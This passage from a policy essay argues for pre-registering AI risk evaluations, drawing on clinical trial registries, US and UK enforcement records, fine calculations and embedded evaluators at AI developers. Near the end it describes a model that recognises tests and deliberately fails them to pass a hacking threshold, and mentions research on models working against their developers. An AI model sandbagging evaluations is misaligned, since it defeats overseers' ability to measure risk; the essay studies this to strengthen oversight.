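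A compute limit goes out of date, though. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations three years later using about 1.25 × 10²⁵. A revenue limit misses a company that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing yet. Both limits still help decide which companies have to file, because outsiders can roughly check who exceeds them.

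It is not settled which tests a company has to file. The type of risk is a fairly good guide, since developers already sort their tests into areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The most natural trigger is whether a result is used in a release decision, but this is also the easiest to evade. An engineer can run a test and describe it as a quick check if the score is alarming, or include it in the system card as an evaluation if the score is reassuring.

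British medical research may have a similar problem. The Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees research ethics committees, publishes a list of approved trials for which it has no registration number. The HRA's *Clinical trial registration report 2024* (2026) gives the reason for at least 15 of them as "Sponsor no longer considers this a clinical trial". The sponsor is the organisation responsible for the study. One of the 15 has "Randomised Controlled Trial" in its title. The sponsor may have dropped the randomised part, but the list doesn't show whether it did.

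A definition can also leave out most of a field without anyone evading it. According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, most of which US law did not require to be registered. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 trials that still had no results on the site in October 2020. It counted only four of them as covered by the law, but the true number was probably higher because a court had recently extended the law to older trials.

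A sensible rule for AI would use size and compute to decide who files, and the type of risk to decide what they file. To cover informal tests, it should depend on what the staff did rather than what they called it. For example, it could apply to any model that attempts more than 100 tasks in a listed risk area and is later released. The rule would have to add up attempts across runs, or a developer could avoid it by splitting a test into batches of 99. It would also cover some routine checks, which is a reason to let developers register those under a standing protocol.

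Regulators could also bar developers from citing an unregistered result as evidence of safety. That would stop developers from presenting a lucky result from an informal test as official evidence, but they could still hide alarming results, which they would not want to cite anyway. To discourage this, regulators could require an executive to sign a statement at release that the registry lists every test the rule covers. The FDA checks for a similar statement in medicine, where companies must certify that they have met their registration duties and can face penalties for a false certificate. An employee who knows about a missing test could also report that the signed statement is false.

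### The American enforcement record

The FDA can fine researchers up to $10,000 a day if they miss the one-year deadline for posting results on ClinicalTrials.gov. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked all 4,209 trials they could identify as due, as of 16 September 2019, under the rule that took effect in 2017.

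| Status of the results | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Posted on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Posted late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not posted | 1,523 | 36.2% |

The share posted on time had not improved since July 2018. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the government could have collected more than $4 billion in fines. They found no record of any fine or other enforcement under the rule. When they asked the FDA about this in 2018, an official replied that the agency's goal was voluntary compliance without legal action.

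The FDA settled its procedure for fines in August 2020, as described in Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020). It first sends a preliminary letter and waits 30 days. If the results are still missing, it publishes a formal notice and waits another 30 days before deciding whether to seek a fine. A sponsor could miss the deadline by years and probably pay nothing if it posted the results within 30 days of the formal notice.

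The FDA has rarely followed a preliminary letter with a formal notice. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, counted 232 preliminary letters since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. The FDA's page listing the formal notices, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, shows no penalty for any of the eight, and none of the dated notices is from 2025. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported that the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026.

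The FDA's letters seem to work. UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, calls the formal notices "highly successful" at getting sponsors to comply. But the FDA has sent an average of only about 18 preliminary letters a year since 2013. On 30 March 2026 the FDA (2026) sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to be missing results. At its average rate, it would need more than 160 years to send a preliminary letter for each of those trials.

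The reminders are cheaper and may help, but they carry no new penalty. The FDA's analysis in 2026 found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers. The 2019 figure was 36.2%, but the two analyses selected trials differently, so the real improvement could be smaller or larger. Europe's medicines regulator has also begun to enforce its disclosure rules, according to GMJ News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (2026).

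People disagree about why sponsors don't report. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said that companies were "far too often" suppressing unfavourable results. The lawyers Wicks and Clissold think a few may do this but mostly see missed deadlines, staff turnover, unclear responsibility and sponsors that no longer exist. The 2019 data mostly fit the lawyers' explanation. The odds of reporting on time were about 12 times as high for sponsors with the most trials as for the smallest sponsors. Trials sponsored by the US government, which has no share price to protect, had the worst record of any group, with 31.4% reported on time. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported, as one would expect if some companies were deliberately holding results back.

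Large AI developers resemble the experienced sponsors. They have compliance staff and could easily meet a filing deadline, so a missing entry would be more suspicious than a missing trial from a small hospital. A high overall filing rate would therefore be weak evidence of honesty, because the few missing tests might be the ones that matter.

Outsiders can do some of the regulator's work. The FDA does not publicly track compliance, so the Bennett Institute's website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* lists each overdue trial and its sponsor. The institute was still updating it in November 2026. It can identify overdue trials because the registry shows when each trial finished, which lets anyone work out when the results are due. US law also makes sponsors answerable for what their entries say, even if the entries are out of date. An AI registry should likewise show when each evaluation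 finished and make registrants answerable for their entries.

### Registering at the moment of approval

Medical journals refuse to publish unregistered trials, but this penalty takes effect after the work is over. By then it is too late for a researcher who forgot to register, and the penalty doesn't deter a company that never meant to publish. Britain registers many trials much earlier, when researchers apply for permission to start.

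Ethics committees already made registration a condition of approval, but an audit by the HRA found that more than one in ten trials ignored it. On 1 January 2022 the HRA therefore began to register drug trials automatically, at no charge, if they came through the joint application to an ethics committee and the medicines regulator. The steps are simple:

1. The researchers fill in their application, which already contains most of what a registry needs.
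2. After approval, the HRA's system sends those details to ISRCTN, a British registry.
3. ISRCTN asks the sponsor for anything missing, issues a number and reports it to the HRA.

A sponsor can opt out by using ClinicalTrials.gov instead. It can also ask to delay publication, but it is still expected to register a minimal record and get a number, much like a sealed entry. Registration is not fully automatic, however. The HRA's *Registering a clinical trial* warns sponsors that passing on the details "does not mean that the trial is registered", because the sponsor still has to complete the entry. Since 28 April 2026, sponsors of drug trials have also been legally required to register before the first participant joins or within 90 days of approval, whichever comes first.

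Registration in Britain is now close to complete. The HRA's *New research transparency data on UK clinical trials published* (2026) reports that 94% of 1,346 trials approved in 2024 had registered or were doing so. Automatic registration can explain only part of this, since 72% of the trials were on ClinicalTrials.gov and only 26% on ISRCTN. Publicity may also have helped. The HRA first published its list of trials in 2023, and its *New clinical trial registration report published* shows that the share with no registration number and no explanation fell from 10% to 4% in the next year's figures.

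Researchers told the HRA they had published results on a registry for only 32% of trials that ended in 2023. They said they had not for another 44%, and they never sent in a final report for the remaining 24%. Researchers need the ethics committee's approval to begin a trial, but they need nothing more from the committee once the trial is over.

A funder can put pressure on researchers for longer, because it pays in instalments. Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC, 2025) requires the trials it funds to use ISRCTN or certain other registries. After it began threatening to suspend funding, the share of trials that complied rose from 56% to 98%. Three researchers ignored several reminders, but all three registered once the MRC told them it was drafting formal suspension letters, so it never had to send one.

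This is encouraging, but every trial in the MRC's review was already on some public registry, so the threat mostly moved researchers to the right one. Of the 42 trials on ISRCTN that started after the change, only 33 had registered on time, before recruiting anyone. The MRC could not penalise one trial because its audit came years after the trial had finished, when there was no funding left to suspend.

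AI developers don't need an ethics committee's permission to test a model, so registration would have to be tied to another step, possibly the start of the test. The testing software could send the registry a draft entry with the model's hash, the list of tasks and the time, and start the test only after receiving a registration number. The developer would then have to complete the entry, as British sponsors do, and incomplete entries would be visible. As with run logs, a developer could avoid this by using other software, but could no longer blame a failure to register on forgetting.

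### What the AI laws require

California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026), an article published by News From The States. But none of the four main sets of rules for advanced AI requires developers to register their tests in advance.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, already requires some of what a registry would. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The published thresholds have a public date, but they can be descriptions instead of numbers, and the law doesn't require a plan for each test or a list of all the tests. A developer that changes its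 framework also has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could see a bad score, relax the threshold and release the model before the public learned of the change.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The state has already opened a registration system, but it registers developers, not their tests, so a company could be registered without having filed an evaluation plan.

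Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is broadly similar, but from 2028 it also requires large developers to have an independent audit every year. No other state required this when the law was signed, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who can read internal records might find tests that a system card left out. But a yearly audit may come months after a release, and if the plans exist only on the company's computers, the auditor has to trust the company's dates.

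The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them under standardised protocols, as Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. The EU's Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives these developers a way to show they comply. Companies that sign it must define in advance which levels of risk they will accept, and must normally report their evaluation results to the EU's AI Office by the time they release a model. But the code doesn't require a dated plan for each test, and the full reports are confidential. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code came out, but the Act still binds it.

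Any of these rules would come much closer to pre-registration if it also required developers to file each test plan with somebody else before the test and, when they release a model, to list every test they had started. Neither requirement would make a government decide how to test a model, so they may be easier to pass than a law that sets standards.

### New York City's hiring law

A disclosure law can be in force for years and produce little disclosure. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers who use it must have an independent auditor check it for bias each year, publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use is a separate violation, so an employer who broke the law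 every day for a year could owe about $546,000.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers software only if the software's score largely replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The students could not tell whether an employer that published nothing was breaking the law, was exempt or did not use such software at all.

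The city relied mainly on complaints. The New York State comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the responsible department received only two in two years. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

Complaints would work even worse for AI evaluations, because the public has no reason to suspect that a particular test took place, whereas job applicants may at least suspect that software rejected them. The regulator would have to look for unregistered evaluations itself. A developer that thinks it has nothing to register should also have to file a short statement saying so and explaining why. Filing nothing would then be a violation, and outsiders could challenge the developer's reasons.

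### How large a fine has to be

A developer that cared only about money would register when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that it gets caught and fined, F is the fine and G is what it gains by breaking the rule. With a 10% chance and a $1 million fine, the maximum for a first violation in New York, the expected cost is $100,000.

The main benefit of not registering is that a developer stays free to leave out an alarming result that would have delayed a release; the hour saved by skipping a form matters much less. If a new model raises revenue by 10% and the result would have held it back for a week, leaving it out gains the developer 10% of a week's revenue.

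| | Developer with $500 million in annual revenue | Developer with $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing a week earlier | $0.96 million | $96 million |
| Expected cost of a $1 million fine | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| Expected cost of a fine of 3% of revenue | $1.5 million | $150 million |
| Fine needed to cancel out the gain | $9.6 million | $960 million |

A $1 million fine doesn't deter either developer. For the larger one, it would be trivial even if the regulator caught every offender. A fine of 3% of revenue, which the EU's AI Act allows for developers of general-purpose models, deters both in this example. But if the result would have delayed the release by four weeks, that fine would be large enough only if the chance of getting caught rose from 10% to about 26%.

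These figures probably overstate the gain, because revenue isn't profit and a delayed customer may buy later. They also leave out damage to the company's reputation. On the other hand, they are based on the regulator fining every offender it catches. If it fined only one in ten, the expected cost of a $1 million fine would fall to $10,000, and the FDA's record suggests that the real share may be even lower.

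Counting each unregistered test as a separate violation would strengthen deterrence. A developer that hid 20 tests could face $20 million in fines. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine would be $2 million, enough to deter the smaller developer but not the larger one. Raising the chance of detection through run logs, the signed statement at release and whistleblower protection would be better still, since doubling that chance has the same effect as doubling the fine.

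### Withholding something the developer wants

The MRC got results without fining anyone because researchers still needed its money. AI developers also depend on other people, some of whom could insist on registration without a new law.

*AI Model Registries* proposes enforcing registration mainly through the businesses that use advanced models, with fines as a backup. These businesses would have to check that each model is on a government register, and they could not use it if it wasn't. The register would include evaluation results, but developers would not have to submit evaluation plans in advance. Lawmakers could extend the idea by letting cloud companies host a new model only if its developer has registered its tests and has no overdue results.

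For a large developer, losing its cloud customers would cost far more than a $1 million fine, and the cloud hosts would do much of the checking. There are only a few big hosts, so a regulator could easily supervise them. But some hosts develop models themselves or hold shares in companies that do, which gives them a reason to be lenient. A ban would be hard to impose on a model that hospitals and banks already use, so the check has to come before launch. The check would miss models that a developer uses only inside its own company, and models that people download and run themselves.

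The proposal also borrows a feature from company registers, which list a person to receive legal papers. If every evaluation entry listed someone responsible for the results, a developer couldn't later blame staff turnover or say that the task belonged to another team.

Governments could also refuse to buy models from developers with missing or overdue entries. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, 2% of it from government contracts, could lose $1 billion a year. But officials might grant exceptions for the models they most want, which are likely to be the most capable ones. Publishing every exception would make this harder to do quietly.

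Outside evaluators have less power because they depend on developers for access, but their contracts could allow developers to cite their findings only with a registry number. Developers like to mention outside tests in their system cards, so this condition would give evaluators some leverage. Conferences could also refuse unregistered safety papers, but this would not affect system cards, which are not submitted to conferences.

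Consumer protection law could make voluntary promises more binding. US law bans deceptive business practices, so the Federal Trade Commission could act if a developer advertised that it registers every risk evaluation and then hid some. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. SB 53 goes further for the developers it covers, with penalties of up to $1 million for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

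In both cases someone has to prove that the statement was misleading. "We tested the model extensively" is almost impossible to disprove, but a single missing registry entry would disprove "we registered all our biology tests before running them". A careful developer can avoid this risk by never making such a specific claim, and probably will unless large customers or evaluators ask for it in a contract.

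## How registration becomes a formality and what might prevent it

A developer can register every test, have nothing overdue and owe no fines, and still tell the public very little. It may have filed the entries after running the tests, written plans too vague to break, departed from the plans without saying so, or ignored the results. Economists, doctors and psychologists have used registries for longer, and researchers who measured how registration works in those fields found that it often goes wrong.

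### Late entries and vague plans

The American Economic Association opened a registry of randomised trials in 2013. Researchers may register a trial even after it has finished. *Research Registries* (Abrams, Libgober and List, 2020) examined 1,792 registered trials that started after 1 January 2014. Researchers registered only 47% of them before treatment began, 30% during treatment and 23% after it ended.

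Some of the latecomers may not have heard of the new registry, so Abrams and colleagues looked at people who had used it more than once. Of 319 lead researchers with several trials, 231 had registered at least one more than a week late. Another count found that 98 had registered several late, on dates more than three months apart, so they knew about the registry by the second time. Some were probably just disorganised, but waiting also lets a researcher register only the trials that work.

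The website displays a small orange clock beside entries filed on time and a grey one beside late ones. Abrams et al. knew the registry well, but they had never noticed the clocks until they began their study, and neither had most of the colleagues they asked.

An early entry does little good if it is vague. Research assistants scored the main outcomes in 300 entries filed on time on a scale from 0 to 5. The right-hand column below adds a rough equivalent for a hacking test.

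| Score | Example from the economics study | Equivalent for a hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Health | Hacking ability |
| 1 | Nutritional intake | Ability to exploit software flaws |
| 2 | Number of fruits eaten | Number of tasks solved |
| 3 | Fruits eaten at school per week | Tasks solved within ten attempts |
| 4 | The same, during the spring quarter | The same, by the release candidate with safeguards off |
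| 5 | Bananas eaten at school per week during the spring quarter | The same, as a share of 60 listed tasks |

The typical outcome scored 2, and none scored 5. In a sample of 300 early entries from ClinicalTrials.gov, the typical outcome scored 3, so medicine was somewhat better. A developer whose entry scored 2 could still choose the tasks, the number of attempts and the model version after seeing the results.

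Some economists attach a fuller analysis plan. Abrams and colleagues found one for 11% of trials, while Duflo, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *In Praise of Moderation*, put the share at about a third. In a random sample of 25 of these plans, Duflo and colleagues found that the length ranged from one page to 30. They think a short entry is usually enough, and that a strong expectation of long plans can prevent worthwhile experiments. But they make an exception for studies in which somebody involved has a large stake in the result. A developer testing its own model clearly has such a stake.

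### Plans that nobody compares with the results

Between February 2015 and November 2017, the journal *Psychological Science* published 27 studies with a badge showing that the researchers had pre-registered them. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) compared each study with its plan and asked the study's researchers for comments. Only two studies had followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation, 15 disclosed some and nine disclosed none. The deviations mostly concerned the number of participants, the rules for excluding data and the statistical analysis. Many may have been harmless, but a reader who relied on the badge would not have known about them.

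Outcome switching is more serious because it changes the question the study appears to answer. The best-known attempt to police it is COMPare, a project led by the British doctor Ben Goldacre. For six weeks in late 2015, the team checked every trial in five leading medical journals against the earlier protocol or registry entry. All five journals had endorsed guidelines requiring authors to declare any change of outcome. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) report in *COMPare* that 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies that called for a correction letter. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added more than five outcomes per trial without declaring them as new.

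The COMPare team sent a letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published none. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that the team had ignored later amendments and relied on early registry entries that were often vague or out of date. They had a point, but it hardly defends the registry, because an entry can't constrain an article if it is too vague to check the article against.

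Ofosu and Posner's *Pre-analysis Plans* (2021) found similar problems in political science and economics. It reviewed 195 plans filed between 2011 and 2016 and compared 93 of them with the papers that followed. Only about three in five papers reported all their main registered hypotheses. Nearly a fifth tested new hypotheses, usually without telling readers they were new.

Abrams and colleagues found papers for 119 of their 300 entries. About a quarter of the papers added a main outcome, and about a quarter left one out. In a typical paper, 90% of the main outcomes matched the registered description, but the descriptions were vague enough to make matching easy. For example, a researcher who registers "number of tasks solved" can report almost any count of solved tasks and still match the plan.

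Rating AI developers on how well they keep their plans would favour those who promise very little. *IatroBench*, which lists its departures from its plan one by one in a table, would score worse than a company that had registered two sentences and kept to both. A fair rating would also have to measure how specific each plan was.

### Results that change nothing

A developer can also report a worrying result in full and then carry on as before. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examines how often this happens. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about leading models. The team classed 211 of these as evidence of a possible safety hazard under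 the developers' own safety frameworks.

Of those 211 findings, 179 met the team's criteria for a significant risk. For each of these, the team looked for a public statement in which the company described a specific fix, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and linked it to the finding. For 154 of the 179 (86%), it found no such statement proportionate to the risk. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some form, but only one case led to binding action.

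An outsider could confirm a proper response for only 25 of the 179 findings. Companies did not necessarily ignore the dangers in the other 86%. A company may fix a problem without crediting the people who found it, or say nothing because a description would help attackers. Some findings probably concerned models that the company was about to replace anyway. Casper has also argued for years that companies should disclose more, so the team had a view on the matter before it began.

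A registry could make it easier to check whether developers act on evaluation results. In an entry for its own test, a developer already states what it will do if the model crosses the threshold, so in the closing report it only needs to say whether it did so. For findings by outsiders, the registry could add a field for the developer's response and give the developer 30 days to fill it in. "None, because we disagree with the finding" would be an acceptable and useful answer, but "We take all such findings seriously" would be unacceptable because it would fit every case. If the developer claims to have fixed the problem, the original evaluator could file a short new entry and repeat the test.

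### Better forms and earlier deadlines

A better form is the easiest remedy for vague plans. In *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, Bakker and colleagues compared 53 plans written on a detailed form with 53 written on a nearly blank one, both offered by the Open Science Framework. They scored how much freedom each plan left the researchers. A randomly chosen plan on the detailed form would be stricter than one on the nearly blank form about three times out of four, though neither form removed all the freedom.

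The detailed form may not explain all of the improvement. Researchers who used it also had someone check that their plan was complete, and could win a $1,000 prize for publishing a study they had registered this way. People who enter such a competition are perhaps more careful to begin with. Even so, asking researchers "how many attempts will the model get at each task?" is very likely to produce more answers than giving them a blank box labelled "methods".

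Late entries need a different remedy. Abrams and colleagues mathematically modeled how a researcher chooses when to register. Registering early shows confidence in an idea but commits the researcher before they know whether the experiment will work. Registering late lets the researcher see the result first and then decide whether registration is worth the trouble. If the registry stopped accepting late entries, the researcher would have to choose between registering early and not registering at all.

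Suppose researchers run 100 trials. They register 45 on time and never register 15. For the other 40, they wait for the results and then register half, so the registry ends up with 65 entries. A ban on late registration would remove 20 of those entries, but the registry would still grow if researchers registered more than 20 of the 40 trials at the start. When Abrams and colleagues fitted their model to the real pattern of registrations, the ban increased the total under several sets of assumptions. In the model, it would also lead some researchers to drop the experiment.

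That cost would be worse for AI. A developer that skips a danger test because it missed a filing deadline makes everyone less safe. And where the law requires registration, the developer shouldn't have the option of not registering. It would be better to accept late entries and list them separately, as disclosures instead of registrations. The developer would get no credit for planning ahead, but the test would still appear in the record.

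Duflo and colleagues suggest exposing unreported deviations with a "populated" plan, a short public report written after the study. In it, the researchers go through the original plan, fill in the results and explain anything they couldn't do. They can then write the main paper however they like. A registry could produce the template automatically from the entry, with a box for every result the developer promised, so that any omitted result would leave a visibly empty box.

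### Reviewing the plan before the test

Registered Reports go further, because reviewers can reject a bad plan. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites Scheel, Schijen and Lakens's comparison of psychology papers, in which the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports.

Part of the 52-point gap may come from selection rather than honest reporting. Researchers with a risky idea have more to gain from a journal that promises to publish whatever the result. Many Registered Reports also repeat earlier studies, often ones that people had reason to doubt. Both would lower the success rate of Registered Reports even if everybody in both groups reported everything.

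A rough calculation suggests how much selection could explain. Given the usual 20% chance of missing a real effect, about 80% of the hypotheses in the ordinary papers would have succeeded if all of them had been true and the researchers had hidden nothing. Good guessing therefore can't easily explain a rate of 96%, unless the studies were much more sensitive than usual. Riskier hypotheses could in principle explain all of the other 36 points, from 80% down to 44%. With a 5% rate of false alarms, 44% would succeed if about 52% of the hypotheses were true, which is quite believable for risky ideas and doubtful findings. The comparison is therefore good evidence that ordinary papers leave things out, but weaker evidence of how much the format helps.

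Early review would help AI risk evaluations mainly by letting reviewers point out flaws, such as tasks that are too hard or only two days of elicitation, while there is still time to fix them. Reviewing every pre-release test this way is too slow, so reviewers could instead examine a developer's standing protocol once or twice a year.

### Checking by software and by lot

COMPare took a team many hours of unpaid work, which is one reason nobody does the same for every trial. Software could do some of this checking for an AI registry. If both the plan and the report are structured forms, a simple program can compare the threshold, the number of tasks, the attempts per task and the hash of the model. Plans written in prose are harder to check. When Bakker's team had people count the hypotheses in each plan, their counts matched for only 14% of the plans. A language model would still give a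 number, but there is no correct one if careful readers can't agree on what the plan promises.

Software can still reduce the work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 entries a year hide an important change. If a program catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, reviewers would read 180 entries instead of 1,000. Half of those would be false alarms, and reviewers would miss ten entries that hide a change. Developers would run the same program before submitting, which would remove honest mistakes but also let them learn which wording gets through. The registry should therefore also have people check some of the entries that the program passes.

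Random selection is the obvious way to choose which reports to audit. Suppose a developer files 50 entries a year and misreports five of them. An auditor who checks five at random each year has a 42% chance of picking at least one misreported entry in a single year, and about an 81% chance over three years. Checking ten a year raises the one-year chance to 69%.

These odds depend on the developer misreporting fairly often. If a developer reports 49 tests honestly and misreports only the one that would have stopped a release, a random audit of five entries has a 90% chance of missing it. Auditors should therefore check every entry behind a release decision and sample only the rest at random. Neither software nor an auditor who sees only the registry can find a test that the developer never filed.

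### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone working inside the developer could find it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand and what the company understands. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their reports.

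OpenAI has a similar arrangement with Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for AI models secretly working against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which six of its staff study models during training, testing and use inside the company. OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work.

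Neither arrangement was designed for checking a registry, but people with this access could do it fairly easily:

1. The registry gives the evaluators the dates, task lists and model hashes from the developer's entries, including the sealed ones.
2. The evaluators search the company's records of computing jobs for any run of those tasks, on any version of the model.
3. They compare the earliest run with the filing date, and the number of runs with the number reported.
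4. They look for runs of other danger tests that match no entry, and ask the staff responsible about them.
5. They publish one of three verdicts for each entry: the records match, the records don't match, or the records are too incomplete to tell.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators organise their work around verifying or falsifying the developer's safety claims. Checking registry entries fits that role, since "this entry lists every run" is a much easier claim to falsify than "our model is under control". Another Apollo Research post argues that outsiders should routinely examine how a company trained a model, including intermediate versions, training records and the company's response to warning signs. Evaluators doing that would already be looking at many of the records needed to check a registry entry.

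Access doesn't guarantee any of this, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Evaluators can work alongside engineers for months and produce nothing that an outsider could check. When Anthropic announced its terms, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

A dispute over redacted evidence was still open in early December 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A British parliamentary committee asked for the full text. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the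 information could help competitors move faster, but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This helps, but readers still have to trust METR on the most important parts. This should be much less of a problem when checking registry entries. A finding that a company's records match its entry would reveal nothing to competitors, so there would be little reason to redact it.

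The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out what would make embedded evaluators credible. They should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate, and their pay must not depend on what they find. The company should give them the same access as its own senior risk staff, let them speak directly to the board and protect them from retaliation. It may redact findings only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. White's letter gives no end date for the redactions in METR's report. Several signatories run organisations that would do this work, so they stand to benefit from more of it, though the conditions would restrict them as well as the companies.

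Not everyone thinks METR meets such conditions. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to decline the audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

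The complaint about authority is hard to answer while evaluators get access only if the company agrees. The complaint about independence is weaker, judging by what METR has published. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February edition, concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. The law could require companies to admit evaluators to check registry entries, and the registry could choose and rotate those evaluators.

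Assessors' reports can also come too late. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every three months. A developer can test and release a model in less time than that, so the verdicts on its registry entries would have to appear separately, before the release.

### A faithful record of a bad test

The test can be worthless even if all these remedies work, meaning that the developer files a precise plan on time, follows it exactly and reports everything, and an evaluator inside the company confirms that there were no other runs.

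The most worrying reason is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research says its joint work with OpenAI has shown that awareness of being evaluated affects models' behaviour. In the 60-task hacking test described earlier, the developer clears a model if it solves no more than five tasks. A model that can solve 30% of such tasks would almost never pass. But if it recognises each task as a test 80% of the time and deliberately fails whenever it does, it will solve about 6% of the tasks and have an 85% chance of passing.

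Registration does not prevent this, and an auditor would find every record in order. A larger test makes the problem worse, because with 200 tasks the same model would pass almost every time, with a narrower interval around the wrong number.

A test may also examine the wrong thing, or examine it too late. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example of a model that can spot errors added to a published laboratory protocol. This ability isn't direct evidence that the model can help someone whose experiment has failed. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A developer could have registered an excellent plan for testing the finished model, followed it exactly, and still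 missed the problem.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) makes criticisms that would be just as strong if Anthropic had registered every test behind its report in advance. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and much less because of their training or safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

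A second review by METR shows where registration would have helped. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Whether a model has crossed a threshold should have a definite answer. Registering a number would have provided one, though it would not have shown whether the number was sensible.

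The objection is that registration could do harm by making a weak test look strong. People associate pre-registration with medical trials, where a regulator also reviews the design, so they may assume that somebody has reviewed a pre-registered AI test too. Readers have already credited evaluators with more than they claimed. METR once had to explain that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. A developer has good reason not to correct such a misunderstanding, since "all our safety tests were pre-registered" would look good in a system card. If the public became less wary as a result, it might be less safe than it would have been without a registry.

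This is the most serious argument against a registry, and there is only a partial reply to it. A registry can establish that a developer chose its threshold before it saw the score, and that it reported the tests it said it would run. It can't establish that the test was capable of finding the danger, and nobody should run a registry on the pretence that it can. But a full record makes a bad test easier to criticise, because critics can see what the developer did. In the example of the model that holds back, an expert who read the entry could see that the plan had no check for whether the model recognised the tasks, whereas without the entry they would see only a low score. Barnett and Thiergart would have the developer state explicitly that it assumes the model performed as well as it could.

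### What the labels should say

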